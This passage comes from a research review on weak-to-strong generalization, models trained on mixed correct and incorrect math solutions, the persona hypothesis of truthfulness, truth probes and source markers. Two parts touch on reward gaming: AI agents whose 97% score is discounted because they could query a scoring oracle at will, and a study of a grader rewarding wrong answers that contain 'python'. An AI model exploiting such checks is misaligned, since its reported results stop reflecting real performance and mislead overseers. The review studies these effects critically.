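The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. If ε is 0.15 instead, the bound rises to 0.33, so the student may be worse than its teacher. Disagreement with the teacher is therefore a good sign only if ε is small. The ideal case, where ε is zero, depends on an average over possible teachers that is usually impossible to compute.

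*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines a student with no more capacity than its teacher, trained until it fits all its labels. In the linear models it studies, limiting the number of labels is enough to keep the student from reproducing the teacher exactly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, and its bounds require a teacher that is fairly accurate and well calibrated.

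Systematic errors remain hard to correct. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers that rely on a misleading cue, much as annotators might take hairlessness as a sign that an animal is a dog. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident. This should help if the student is confident for good reasons, but *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines strong models that become confidently wrong exactly in the teacher's blind spots. It proposes using the variance of the strong model's predictions as an early warning.

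According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the most accurate teacher isn't necessarily the best one for a student, because the student picks up only some of a teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen something similar in early experiments with artificial errors, where students did better when the errors were hard to imitate. Finding out which errors a student will pick up requires some correct labels.

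### A teacher's error rates, estimated by AI agents

In these studies, methods developed by AI agents recovered the largest share of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to work on the problem. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After another five days, the agents had recovered 97%.

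One of their methods, which recovered 78%, is close to Dawid and Skene's. It treats the teacher and the untrained student as two sources:

1. Ask the student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders of the answers, and treat the result as a first opinion.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong, letting the error rates depend on features of the example, such as how confident the teacher is and whether the student's opinion stays the same across wordings.
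3. Combine the two with Bayes's rule. Where the teacher looks unreliable, the student's own opinion decides.
4. Train the student on the resulting labels, then repeat the estimates twice with the improved student.

Another method, which scored 93%, searches the student's activations for a direction that consistently separates the two answers. It has the mirror-image problem, which the agents solved by choosing the orientation that agreed with most of the teacher's labels.

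The 97% should be discounted heavily because the agents had an external check. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the correct answers. The researchers then tried two of the methods on other tasks, unchanged except for some tuning. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the other recovered 75% in mathematics and made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the method with estimated error rates on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They think this was because the student's initial preferences on that data were too weak to correct the teacher's labels.

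## A corpus that solves each problem both correctly and incorrectly

The chess models learned from players who made different mistakes, while OpenAI's students copied a single teacher. Those experiments also differed in task, model and training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the pattern of mistakes. Krestnikov tested that effect by training language models from scratch on mathematics in which every problem has both a correct and an incorrect solution. He kept the format the same and varied the kind of mistake. At first the models seemed to strongly favour correct solutions over ones with scattered mistakes. He later traced most of this effect to the way he had measured it and withdrew three of his claims.

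### Two kinds of wrong solution

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, all worked out step by step. One of them is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which gives 2*x* + 15. A program adds a wrong solution of one of two kinds:

- With *random errors*, the program puts a plausible miscalculation into a step and might arrive at 2*x* + 11. The next problem gets a different slip.
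- With *coherent errors*, the program applies one false rule to every problem of the same type, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. The answer becomes 2*x* + 5, and anyone who knows the rule can predict it.

This extends the distinction between scattered and patterned mistakes from image labels to text. Correct and incorrect solutions are equally common and look alike, so a model can't tell them apart by frequency or style. The four main models have 3.5 to 86 million parameters and a design like GPT-2's. Later runs used the newer Qwen3 design, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

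Krestnikov expected coherent errors to survive because of an idea from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store. The *minimum description length* principle prefers the hypothesis with the smallest total of

bits to describe the hypothesis + bits to describe the data with its help.

A learner can store the correct rule for multiplying out brackets once, but it has to store random wrong answers one by one. On this account, it has a reason to favour the truth over random errors. It has no such reason when the errors are coherent, because a false rule such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c* is just as short as the correct one.

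By the same reasoning, the truth should do better as the number of false rules grows. If the program picks one of two false rules at random for each problem, the learner also has to store which one it picked. That takes one bit per problem, or 5,000 bits for 5,000 problems. With ten false rules, it takes about 16,600 bits.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the same principle in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* to explain why neural networks tend to start with simple shortcuts. They predict that a network will switch to a more complex feature only when there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity, and networks behaved this way on their partly artificial benchmark. This supports the general idea, but the result concerns which features a network uses and is only weak evidence about how it handles two contradictory answers. If both answers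 occur equally often, the best predictor gives each half of the probability, regardless of how long either answer's description is. Compression could therefore favour the truth only in a model that falls short of this optimum.

### How the truth can win every comparison without being favoured

Krestnikov first measured *pairwise accuracy*, the share of problems on which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to an incorrect one. In the first version of the paper, the 86-million-parameter model scored 85% against random errors and 51% against coherent ones.

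When the errors are scattered, a model can pass this test by frequency matching alone. If half the solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are split equally among four wrong answers, a frequency-matching model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. If the error is coherent, there is only one wrong answer and it is as common as the correct one, so the same model scores about 50%.

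Krestnikov's remedy is to add up all the false forms. The *summed share* is

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false form) over all false forms).

For the frequency-matching model this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, which is the neutral value whenever half of the solutions in the corpus are correct. The pairwise test can't even detect a model that leans towards falsehood:

| Probability of the correct answer | Probability of each of four false answers | Pairwise accuracy | Summed share |
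|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 100% | 40% |

Other researchers had found a similar problem with multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing, so a model may give the listed answer a low probability because it has given some to a synonym. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this loss by adding up the probabilities of all the strings with the same meaning and subtracting that of the listed one. Splitting usually lowers the probability of the correct answer in those tests, but in Krestnikov's corpora it lowers the probability of the wrong one.

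### What is left of the preference

To calculate the summed share, a program has to list every false answer the error generator could have produced. The table gives the results for random errors. The last column is for a corpus in which each text contained only one solution to its problem, correct or incorrect.

| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy, both solutions | Summed share, both solutions | Summed share, one solution per text |
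|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the truth therefore has a nine-point advantage over the neutral value, whereas pairwise accuracy suggests 37 points. Below that size, the two corpora give conflicting results.

Small models can have very low shares in the third column without preferring false answers, because a model that can't do the arithmetic spreads its probability over many numbers, only one of which is correct. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a corpus without errors and scoring them against 18 false answers per problem. Their share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters, but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

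On problems the models had not seen in training, the advantage appeared only in larger models. The share was 45.5% at 86 million parameters and 48.5% at 202 million. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters reached 51.2%, which is inconclusive, while a Qwen3 model of almost the same size reached 56.8%. From there up to 3.08 billion parameters, the share stayed between 54.5% and 56.6%, so size didn't help further. However, the big models were trained on less than half of their training text, and longer training might change this result.

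Even the nine points may not all reflect a preference for truth, because the summed share leaves out any probability the model gives to answers that are not on the list. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to the correct answer, 0.35 to the listed errors and 0.15 to wrong answers that the generator never produces. Its share is 0.5/0.85, or 59%, although it has only matched how often the corpus gives the correct answer. Krestnikov acknowledges that the share depends on the list, and that good results on an error-free corpus don't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

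Another of his tests makes this explanation less likely. He gave each problem one, two or four random wrong solutions, so the neutral values were 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The shares at 86 million parameters were 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. To get the last figure by pure frequency matching, the model would have to put about 45% of its probability on answers outside the list. Krestnikov concludes that the preference doesn't shrink when there are more errors, but he doesn't claim that it grows.

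When the models wrote out their own solutions and always chose the most probable next token, those trained on random errors did better at every size than those trained on coherent errors. At 86 million parameters, they solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5%. The gap was largest in factoring (70.4% against 38.3%). Neither group ever got multi-step arithmetic right. Scattered mistakes help here even without a preference for truth, through the same vote that helped the chess models at low temperature and the models that Abreu and colleagues trained on error-prone experts.

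### Coherent errors and the one exception

Against the main coherent rules, the correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, which the first version of the paper treated as below chance. Text length explains at least part of this apparent preference for the false rules. A rule that drops a term produces text about 0.6 tokens shorter on average, and each additional token lowers a solution's probability, so shorter solutions have an advantage. When Krestnikov used only pairs of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. In the runs with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it was within one percentage point of 50%.

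When the errors were coherent, the models mostly favored whichever answer was more frequent in the corpus. Krestnikov varied the mix of correct and incorrect texts for the 3.5-million-parameter model and measured pairwise accuracy, which is a fair test when there is only one false answer.

| Correct / incorrect texts | Pairs in which the model prefers the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 53% |
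| 40 / 60 | 72% |
| 30 / 70 | 85% |
| 20 / 80 | 90% |

A model that matched frequencies perfectly would choose the false answer in every pair once most of the texts were false. This model is too small to match frequencies that exactly, but it does shift toward the false answers, and the correctness of the minority answers does not seem to prevent this.

He also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models chose the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. When he replaced each name with a random one of the same type, they chose the true paragraph about 70% of the time. That figure can't be interpreted, because a pure frequency matcher would score almost 100%. The summed share is also uninformative, because even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,760 possible false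 versions, and a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia text gave the true one a share of only 5.6%.

One coherent rule did lose to the truth, in a separate experiment where the false rule used a stored table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. With a single constant, there is one rule and one false answer per problem, as with the main coherent rules, so the truth's share should have been 50%. It was 62.6% in the smallest model and 55.6% in the largest. Neither splitting nor length can explain this, since there was nothing to split and the solutions were almost the same length. Krestnikov leaves open which property of the rule made the difference. Until that is known, the claim that models don't filter coherent errors holds only for the particular rules he tried.

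A coherent wrong rule may also do worse when it conflicts with other knowledge. When Krestnikov added checks from other areas of mathematics to the problems with coherent errors, pairwise accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million. He did not measure the summed share for this test, so part of the increase may be another artefact. If the effect is real, a reader could likewise ask whether an author's claims about one subject fit what is known about another.

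### Can the model predict the mistake?

A later experiment separated the number of possible errors from their predictability. The false answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten. A *selector* determined which offset to use. The simplest selector was the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. For example, if the table has +6 for the digit 3, the false answer to 23 × 14 is 328 instead of 322. A model can learn this rule. Harder selectors were the sum of two or three last digits, and the hardest used all the numbers in the problem and chose from the full list of possible errors.

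Krestnikov always scored the correct answer against the same list of about 17 false answers, so the neutral value stayed at 50%, or at most 51.3% because some wrong answers coincide.

| How the corpus chose the false answer | Share of the correct answer, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| All numbers in the problem | 53.2–56.1% |
| Two or three digits (up to 474 million only) | 47.6–49.2% |
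| One digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The selector in the second row is a fixed rule with no randomness. None of the models learned it, and correct answers fared about as well as they did against random errors. So it seems to matter less whether an error follows a rule than whether the model can work out the rule.

At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the false answer the corpus used, so the last row doesn't show that the models preferred the false answer. Combined with the summed share, this puts roughly 43% of the probability on the correct answer, 23% on the chosen false one and a third on the rest of the list. The model had only partly learned the selector. The low summed share could reflect a pull towards the false system or less certainty about the correct product. Krestnikov can't tell which, because he had deleted the models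 and saved only ratios of probabilities. The corpora with random and with predictable errors also contained different problems.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The latest version of the paper withdraws three claims made in the first. One is that coherent errors fall below chance, which turned out to be an effect of length. Another is that models of every size prefer the truth over random errors. The third and most ambitious is that this preference grows as the false answers become harder to describe compactly.

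He had built two experiments to show this. In one, the corpus used several false rules, picked at random, and pairwise accuracy jumped with the addition of a second rule. The first version called this its most revealing result, but the summed share for the same 3.5-million-parameter models points to a different conclusion.

| Number of false rules | Pairwise accuracy | Summed share |
|---|---|---|
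| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 78% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 85% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 38.7% |

One would expect a somewhat inaccurate frequency matcher to jump from 47% to 78%, because a second false rule halves the probability of each false answer. The compression account predicted that the share would rise, but it fell.

The other experiment varied the table of stored constants from 1 to 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, the truth's share against the single false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table got longer, but its share against all possible false answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Longer tables were harder to learn, so the models couldn't predict which false answer would appear, and comparing the truth with only that answer inflated its share.

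Krestnikov also compressed the solutions with gzip. Pairwise accuracy tended to be higher where the wrong solutions compressed worse than the correct ones. But adding false rules raises both pairwise accuracy and this compression gap, because it splits the probability and makes the text more varied. When he replaced pairwise accuracy with the summed share for the five multi-rule corpora, the relation changed sign, though five points are too few to establish the reversal.

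Krestnikov keeps compression in the title but now presents it as an interpretation that his experiments don't measure. Its remaining predictions are that the truth gains a small advantage over random errors in large enough models, and that it gains none over most coherent errors. Frequency matching alone predicts the second. The compression account is best read as his reason for running the experiments.

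### Evidence from other experiments

The paper is a preprint by one person, and nearly all of its data are synthetic. Krestnikov has published his code and the results of individual runs, so the work is easy to check, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest evidence to a replication comes from experiments with other aims.

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, fine-tuned models on worked solutions to tasks that a simple algorithm can solve, and added two kinds of errors. *Static* noise alters a finished solution, so a wrong digit in one line has no effect on the lines below. *Dynamic* noise enters while the solution is being computed, so later steps build on the mistake. The models tolerated a great deal of static noise but had trouble with much lower levels of dynamic noise. A dynamic error is coherent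 only within a single solution and need not recur in the next. Still, here too, mistakes did more damage when they were consistent with the steps around them.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text plus up to an equal amount of incorrect data. The model's loss on clean text rose only slightly, though training became unstable and needed larger batches. The low loss shows that the model could still learn from the correct part of the data, but not which answer it would favour where the two parts conflict.

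*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests predictability more sharply, using reinforcement learning. The program that graded a model's answers had a systematic fault in which the word "python" could trigger a reward for a wrong answer. When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% there was only a slight delay. In Krestnikov's corpora, by contrast, a coherent error remained competitive with the correct answer at 50%. The likely reason for the difference is that the grading program always rewarded correct answers, so a trick that worked half the time was the worse strategy, whereas a model trained to predict text gets no extra reward for being correct.

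Coherent errors are also common outside the laboratory. *MalruleLib* (2026) draws on decades of research showing that many of pupils' mistakes in mathematics come from stable false procedures, known as malrules. It turns these procedures into programs that write out a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, which is nearly all one would need to repeat Krestnikov's experiment with human mistakes. The outcome is hard to guess, because real misconceptions may be harder for a model to predict than *ab* + *c*. Existing language models that were given a description of a misconception applied it correctly to a new problem only 47.5% of the time.

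## Authors who are reliable across many subjects

Krestnikov's texts have no authors, so a model trained on them can't learn that someone who gets one thing wrong tends to get other things wrong too. On the web, the same people and organizations write about many subjects. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that language models use this to tell true claims from false ones.

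Joshi and colleagues call the sources of web text *agents*. One agent might be the CDC, the US public health agency, which states that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe. Another is the website InfoWars, which claims that DNA contaminants in the vaccines can trigger cancer. No agent is right about everything, but the ones that are usually right may have traits in common, such as a formal tone or agreement on certain facts. The researchers call a cluster of similar agents a *persona*. They hypothesize that a model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues as that persona would, and that it can do this only if truthful authors in the training data share traits.

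A human reader can reason in the same way. Suppose half of all authors are careful and are right 90% of the time on every subject, while the other half are right 50% of the time. A random author is then right 70% of the time. The reader finds that one author is right on three points she knows about. The odds that he is careful are now 0.9³ to 0.5³, or 5.8 to 1, and she can expect him to be right 84% of the time on a subject she knows nothing about. If reliability on one subject were unrelated to reliability on another, her estimate would stay at 70%. She has an external check on the author, although on other subjects, while a language model would have to rely on traits it can find in the text.

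### Questions that invite popular mistakes

Joshi and colleagues ran their main tests on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed it to provoke *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that are highly probable given the training text. For example, GPT-3 repeats what people write when it answers that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, and a model that predicts text better might do so more often. In contrast, GPT-3 answers that 1241 × 123 is 14812 because it has failed to learn multiplication, and a better model should make fewer such mistakes.

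The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. The best-performing model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access managed 94%. Replies such as "No comment" counted as true, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

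Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues chose many of their questions because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, so the wording of those questions might have confused large models. They give three reasons to doubt this. Larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, although nobody had selected questions that those models got wrong. Paraphrasing the questions changed the results little. When they altered one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. They concede that a weakness tied to the meaning of the questions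 would be harder to rule out.

These scores are for models from 2021, not current ones. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up by Wei, Tay and Le in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size. Fine-tuning also now removes many common misconceptions. A high score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public for five years and may be in the training data.

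### What Alpaca encodes before it answers

Joshi and colleagues put the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a 2023 language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. A second model, which Lin and colleagues had trained to imitate human judges, labelled each answer as truthful or not. Joshi's team then trained a probe to predict this label from Alpaca's activations as it processed the question, before it generated an answer.

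The probe's F1 score, which combines how often its predictions are right with how many cases of each kind it finds, peaked at about 65%. Alpaca answered about 39% of questions truthfully, so random guesses in the same proportion would score about 52%. The probe's accuracy reached about 70%, compared with about 61% for always predicting "untruthful". The signal is real but modest, and the topic alone doesn't explain it, because the signal grew stronger as Alpaca processed more of the question and the probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories.

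The model hasn't generated an answer at this point, so the probe can only detect something about the question. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. This fits the persona hypothesis, since a loaded question may resemble the writing of unreliable authors. But the activations may also simply reflect how tricky the question is.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions are factually unrelated. For example, learning that blood type doesn't influence personality doesn't help a model judge whether one cold day is evidence about the climate. The researchers also trained a version on false answers, and two control versions on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, which are ordinary question sets without popular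 wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, with the last column covering 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BigBench.

| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
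| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Neither control raised truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. Truthfulness also rose in categories that the researchers had left out of training. Training on 20% of the questions, about 160, worked as well as training on 80%. Joshi and colleagues infer that Alpaca could already produce truthful answers and that fine-tuning made the truthful persona its default.

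As the researchers acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. A model that had only learned to contradict the question would therefore score better, though training on TriviaQA or MS MARCO is unlikely to teach that habit. The BigBench questions are a better test of whether the effect extends further. The gain on them was only five points, with a margin of error of about eleven points on each figure, but the drop after training on false answers was too large to be explained by chance. On independent questions, the evidence that unreliability spreads from one subject to others is therefore stronger than the evidence that reliability does.

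The researchers also needed to know which answers were true, both to train the probe and to fine-tune the model. But if their explanation is right, a learner needs an external check on only a few claims to improve its answers on many others.

### An arithmetic world with truthful and untruthful authors

To test whether shared traits are necessary, Joshi and colleagues created a set of texts in which they controlled who was truthful about what. Each text is an equation preceded by an agent's name, which is much like the source tags that other researchers attach to training documents. Every operator has a true and a false reading. For one operator, the true reading adds the last digit of the first number to the last digit of twice the second. The false reading adds the first digit of twice the first number to the last digit of the second. For 37 and 24, the true result is 7 + 8 = 15 and the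 false one is 7 + 4 = 11.

An agent who is truthful about an operator uses its true reading at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20% of the time. The main experiment had seven agents, A to G, and four operators:

1. Agents A, B and C wrote equations with all four operators. In one version of the world, A and B were truthful about all of them and C about none. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap, so there was no truthful cluster.
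2. Agents D to G wrote equations with the first three operators only. D was untruthful about all three, G was truthful about all three, and E and F were in between.
3. A small transformer learned to predict these equations, starting from scratch.
4. The researchers asked it to complete equations by D to G with the fourth operator. It had seen both readings of that operator, but never from these agents.

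In the world with a truthful cluster, the model used the true reading for G and the false one for D fairly consistently over ten runs. Its answers for E and F varied more. In the world without a cluster there was no clear pattern, and the model tended to use the false reading for G, although G had been truthful about everything so far. The training agent that G most resembled was wrong about the fourth operator, and the model extended that mistake to G.

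A related experiment used four agents and 8 to 20 operators. The researchers trained a probe on half the operators to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better when two of the agents were truthful about everything than when each agent was truthful about a different set of operators.

This is good evidence that a model can apply an author's habits in one subject to another, and that it needs a cluster of similar authors to do so, but not that it can tell which cluster is right. The researchers chose at random which reading of each operator to call true. In the four-agent world, two agents were truthful and two were not, so swapping the labels would produce the same kind of data, and the model would learn the same two groups. The anaesthetists' grades had the same mirror-image problem.

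Joshi and colleagues also studied how the model chose between the readings, using probes to look for both the true and the false result in its activations just before it answered. The probes found the true result in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, whether or not the agent was truthful. Probes for the results of unrelated operations reached at most 48%. The model seems to compute both answers and then select the one that fits the author. If large models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they give. That would explain why 160 questions were enough for Alpaca.

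It would also explain how a model can speak as an author whose knowledge differs from its own. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) describe a model that plays Darwin in 1882 and denies all knowledge of DNA in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They ask whether adopting a persona changes only the model's output or also its internal representation of truth. If the representation changes too, a probe's "true" label may mean only that this author would make the claim.

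The arithmetic world is easier than the web in several ways. Its authors sign every equation, while a model reading ordinary text usually has to infer the author from the writing. Its truthful agents agree about nearly everything, unlike real experts. Its true and false readings are also equally hard to compute.

### How one true fact helps to predict the next

Ravfogel and colleagues study a simplified setting without authors, in which facts come in pairs and the two facts in a pair are either both correct or both random. The model's only clue to the second fact's reliability is whether the first is correct, because there are no names or writing styles to go by.

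Suppose 80% of the texts are correct and there are 100 possible answers. The first fact in a text might be the capital of France and the second Churchill's nationality. A model that has memorized both facts could predict the second answer in two ways.

| What the model uses | Probability that the text is correct | Probability of the correct second answer | Probability of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
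| Nothing from the first fact | 80% | 80.2% | 0.2% |
| "Paris" for the capital of France | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.002% |
| "Rome" for the capital of France | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The average loss on the second answer is 1.41 for a model that ignores the first fact and 0.93 for one that checks it, so training rewards checking.

The researchers took a one-layer transformer apart to see how it checks. In an idealized version, reading "France" adds two components to the network's internal state: minus "France" and plus "predict Paris". Reading "Paris" adds the opposite pair, plus "France" and minus "predict Paris", so the four cancel. After "France" and "Rome", four different components remain:

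−"France" + "predict Paris" + "Italy" − "predict Rome".

If the two vectors left over after a wrong pair each have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum has length √2, compared with 0 for the correct pair. The network then rescales its whole state to a fixed length, a step called layer normalization. After a correct pair, the signal for the second answer takes up more of that length, so the prediction is confident. After a wrong pair, the leftover vectors leave less of that length for the signal. The network can do this without a concept of truth, by comparing the answer it remembers with the answer it reads.

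The network memorized the facts first and learned to tell correct texts from incorrect ones much later. The main runs used 512 subjects and 512 answers, and 99% of the texts were correct. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorized the facts and gave the remembered answer with near certainty, even after a false first fact. The truth signal appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the remembered answer after a falsehood. It learned to tell the texts apart later when errors were rarer. It still did so when 99.9% of the texts were correct, but not when all of them were.

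The same two stages appeared in small transformers with a more usual design, trained on pairs of English sentences on topics such as people's languages or birthplaces. But each network learned about only one kind of fact. Ravfogel and colleagues left open whether the signal would transfer from languages to birthplaces, as the persona hypothesis depends on it doing.

The researchers also tested two existing language models. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had to complete sentences about which language someone speaks. It gave the correct answer a probability about four and a half times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A probe on its middle and later layers distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the model's activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones, the probability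 of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. The direction the probe found therefore influences what the model writes.

The researchers took versions of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved throughout its training and gave each version a series of statements. The statements before the last one were either all true or all false. The probe's score in the table is the probability that it ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

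| Training steps | Facts completed correctly | Probe's score | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

In Pythia, memorization and the truth signal grew together, without a sudden second stage, perhaps because a large model's training data keeps introducing new facts. The researchers found no sign that layer normalization creates the signal there. They present their mechanism as one way a truth signal could arise, and it may well arise in other ways in large models.

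### Truth, or something that goes with it

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting some other difference between them. Negation is a simple way to test for this. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of a Llama model. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect. But on sentences with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 rated nearly all true sentences as false and nearly all false ones as true, as would happen if they detected only whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

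In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann raised the negation problem as an objection to earlier probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) replied that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to exam and quiz questions. The layer-by-layer results explain part of the dispute, since a study of a single layer could support either side.

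Transfer between tasks is a harder test, and more relevant to whether reliability carries over between subjects. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results, as in arithmetic or counting. Just instructing the model to judge correctness changed the direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports that probes trained on one task often fail on another, and presents this as evidence against a single, universal truth signal.

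Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a more hopeful result in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Probes transferred much better after training on a greater variety of data sets, while the number of examples mattered less. Variety should help because a cue that works for only one format is useless for the others. But variety would not remove a cue that many data sets share. Formality could be one, since models trained on conflicting biographies have favored formal style.

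Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that some features distinguish truthful authors. They don't know what those features are or whether they are spurious. Ravfogel and colleagues can rule out style because their miniature world has none, but this shows only that a model can form a truth signal without stylistic cues. Even a good probe may not match what the model writes. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note that probes tend to be more accurate than models' own outputs. They argue that this disagreement can have causes other than lying, which is how some researchers had explained it. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, one of the paper's findings is that probes are often better calibrated where the model is uncertain.

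The most damaging evidence comes from *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which made superficial changes to how statements were presented. True and false statements became harder to separate with every probing method, model family and data set it tried, even when the model usually answered the questions correctly. It concludes that models judge truthfulness by superficial resemblance to their training data. Such a signal would work for a well-known fact in familiar wording, but it would be much less useful to the reader of the ten medical books, who wants to know whether an author she trusts on other subjects is also right about the herb.

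## Source markers attached to training documents

The models that Joshi and colleagues studied had to infer the kind of author from the writing. Developers can supply this information directly by starting each training document with a *source marker*, a string such as a tag or web address that shows where the document came from. If documents with one marker keep agreeing with the rest of the training text and documents with another keep conflicting with it, a model might learn to rely on new claims that carry the first marker and discount those that carry the second.

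In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used artificial markers to test whether models learn which sources to trust. They found a small effect that they couldn't fully explain. Other researchers have put markers on real web pages, and their models often learned faster, but that doesn't show that the models learned to doubt bad sources.

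### Two tags with different records

The experiment measures how far a model *internalizes* a document, which means treating its content as true when answering related questions later. A model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would give directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower.

The researchers used random strings of six characters as tags, so that the model couldn't know anything about them beforehand. They also gave famous people made-up names. Suppose the tags are "vokdel" and "mirtas". Training has two stages:

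1. The model reads definitions such as "vokdel xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is another name for Cleopatra. Separate documents contain questions and answers about xyz, and these fit Cleopatra. For example, xyz was a queen. The definition "mirtas abc Socrates" looks the same, but the answers about abc describe someone who lived in the UK. Every "vokdel" definition agrees with the answers, and no "mirtas" definition does.
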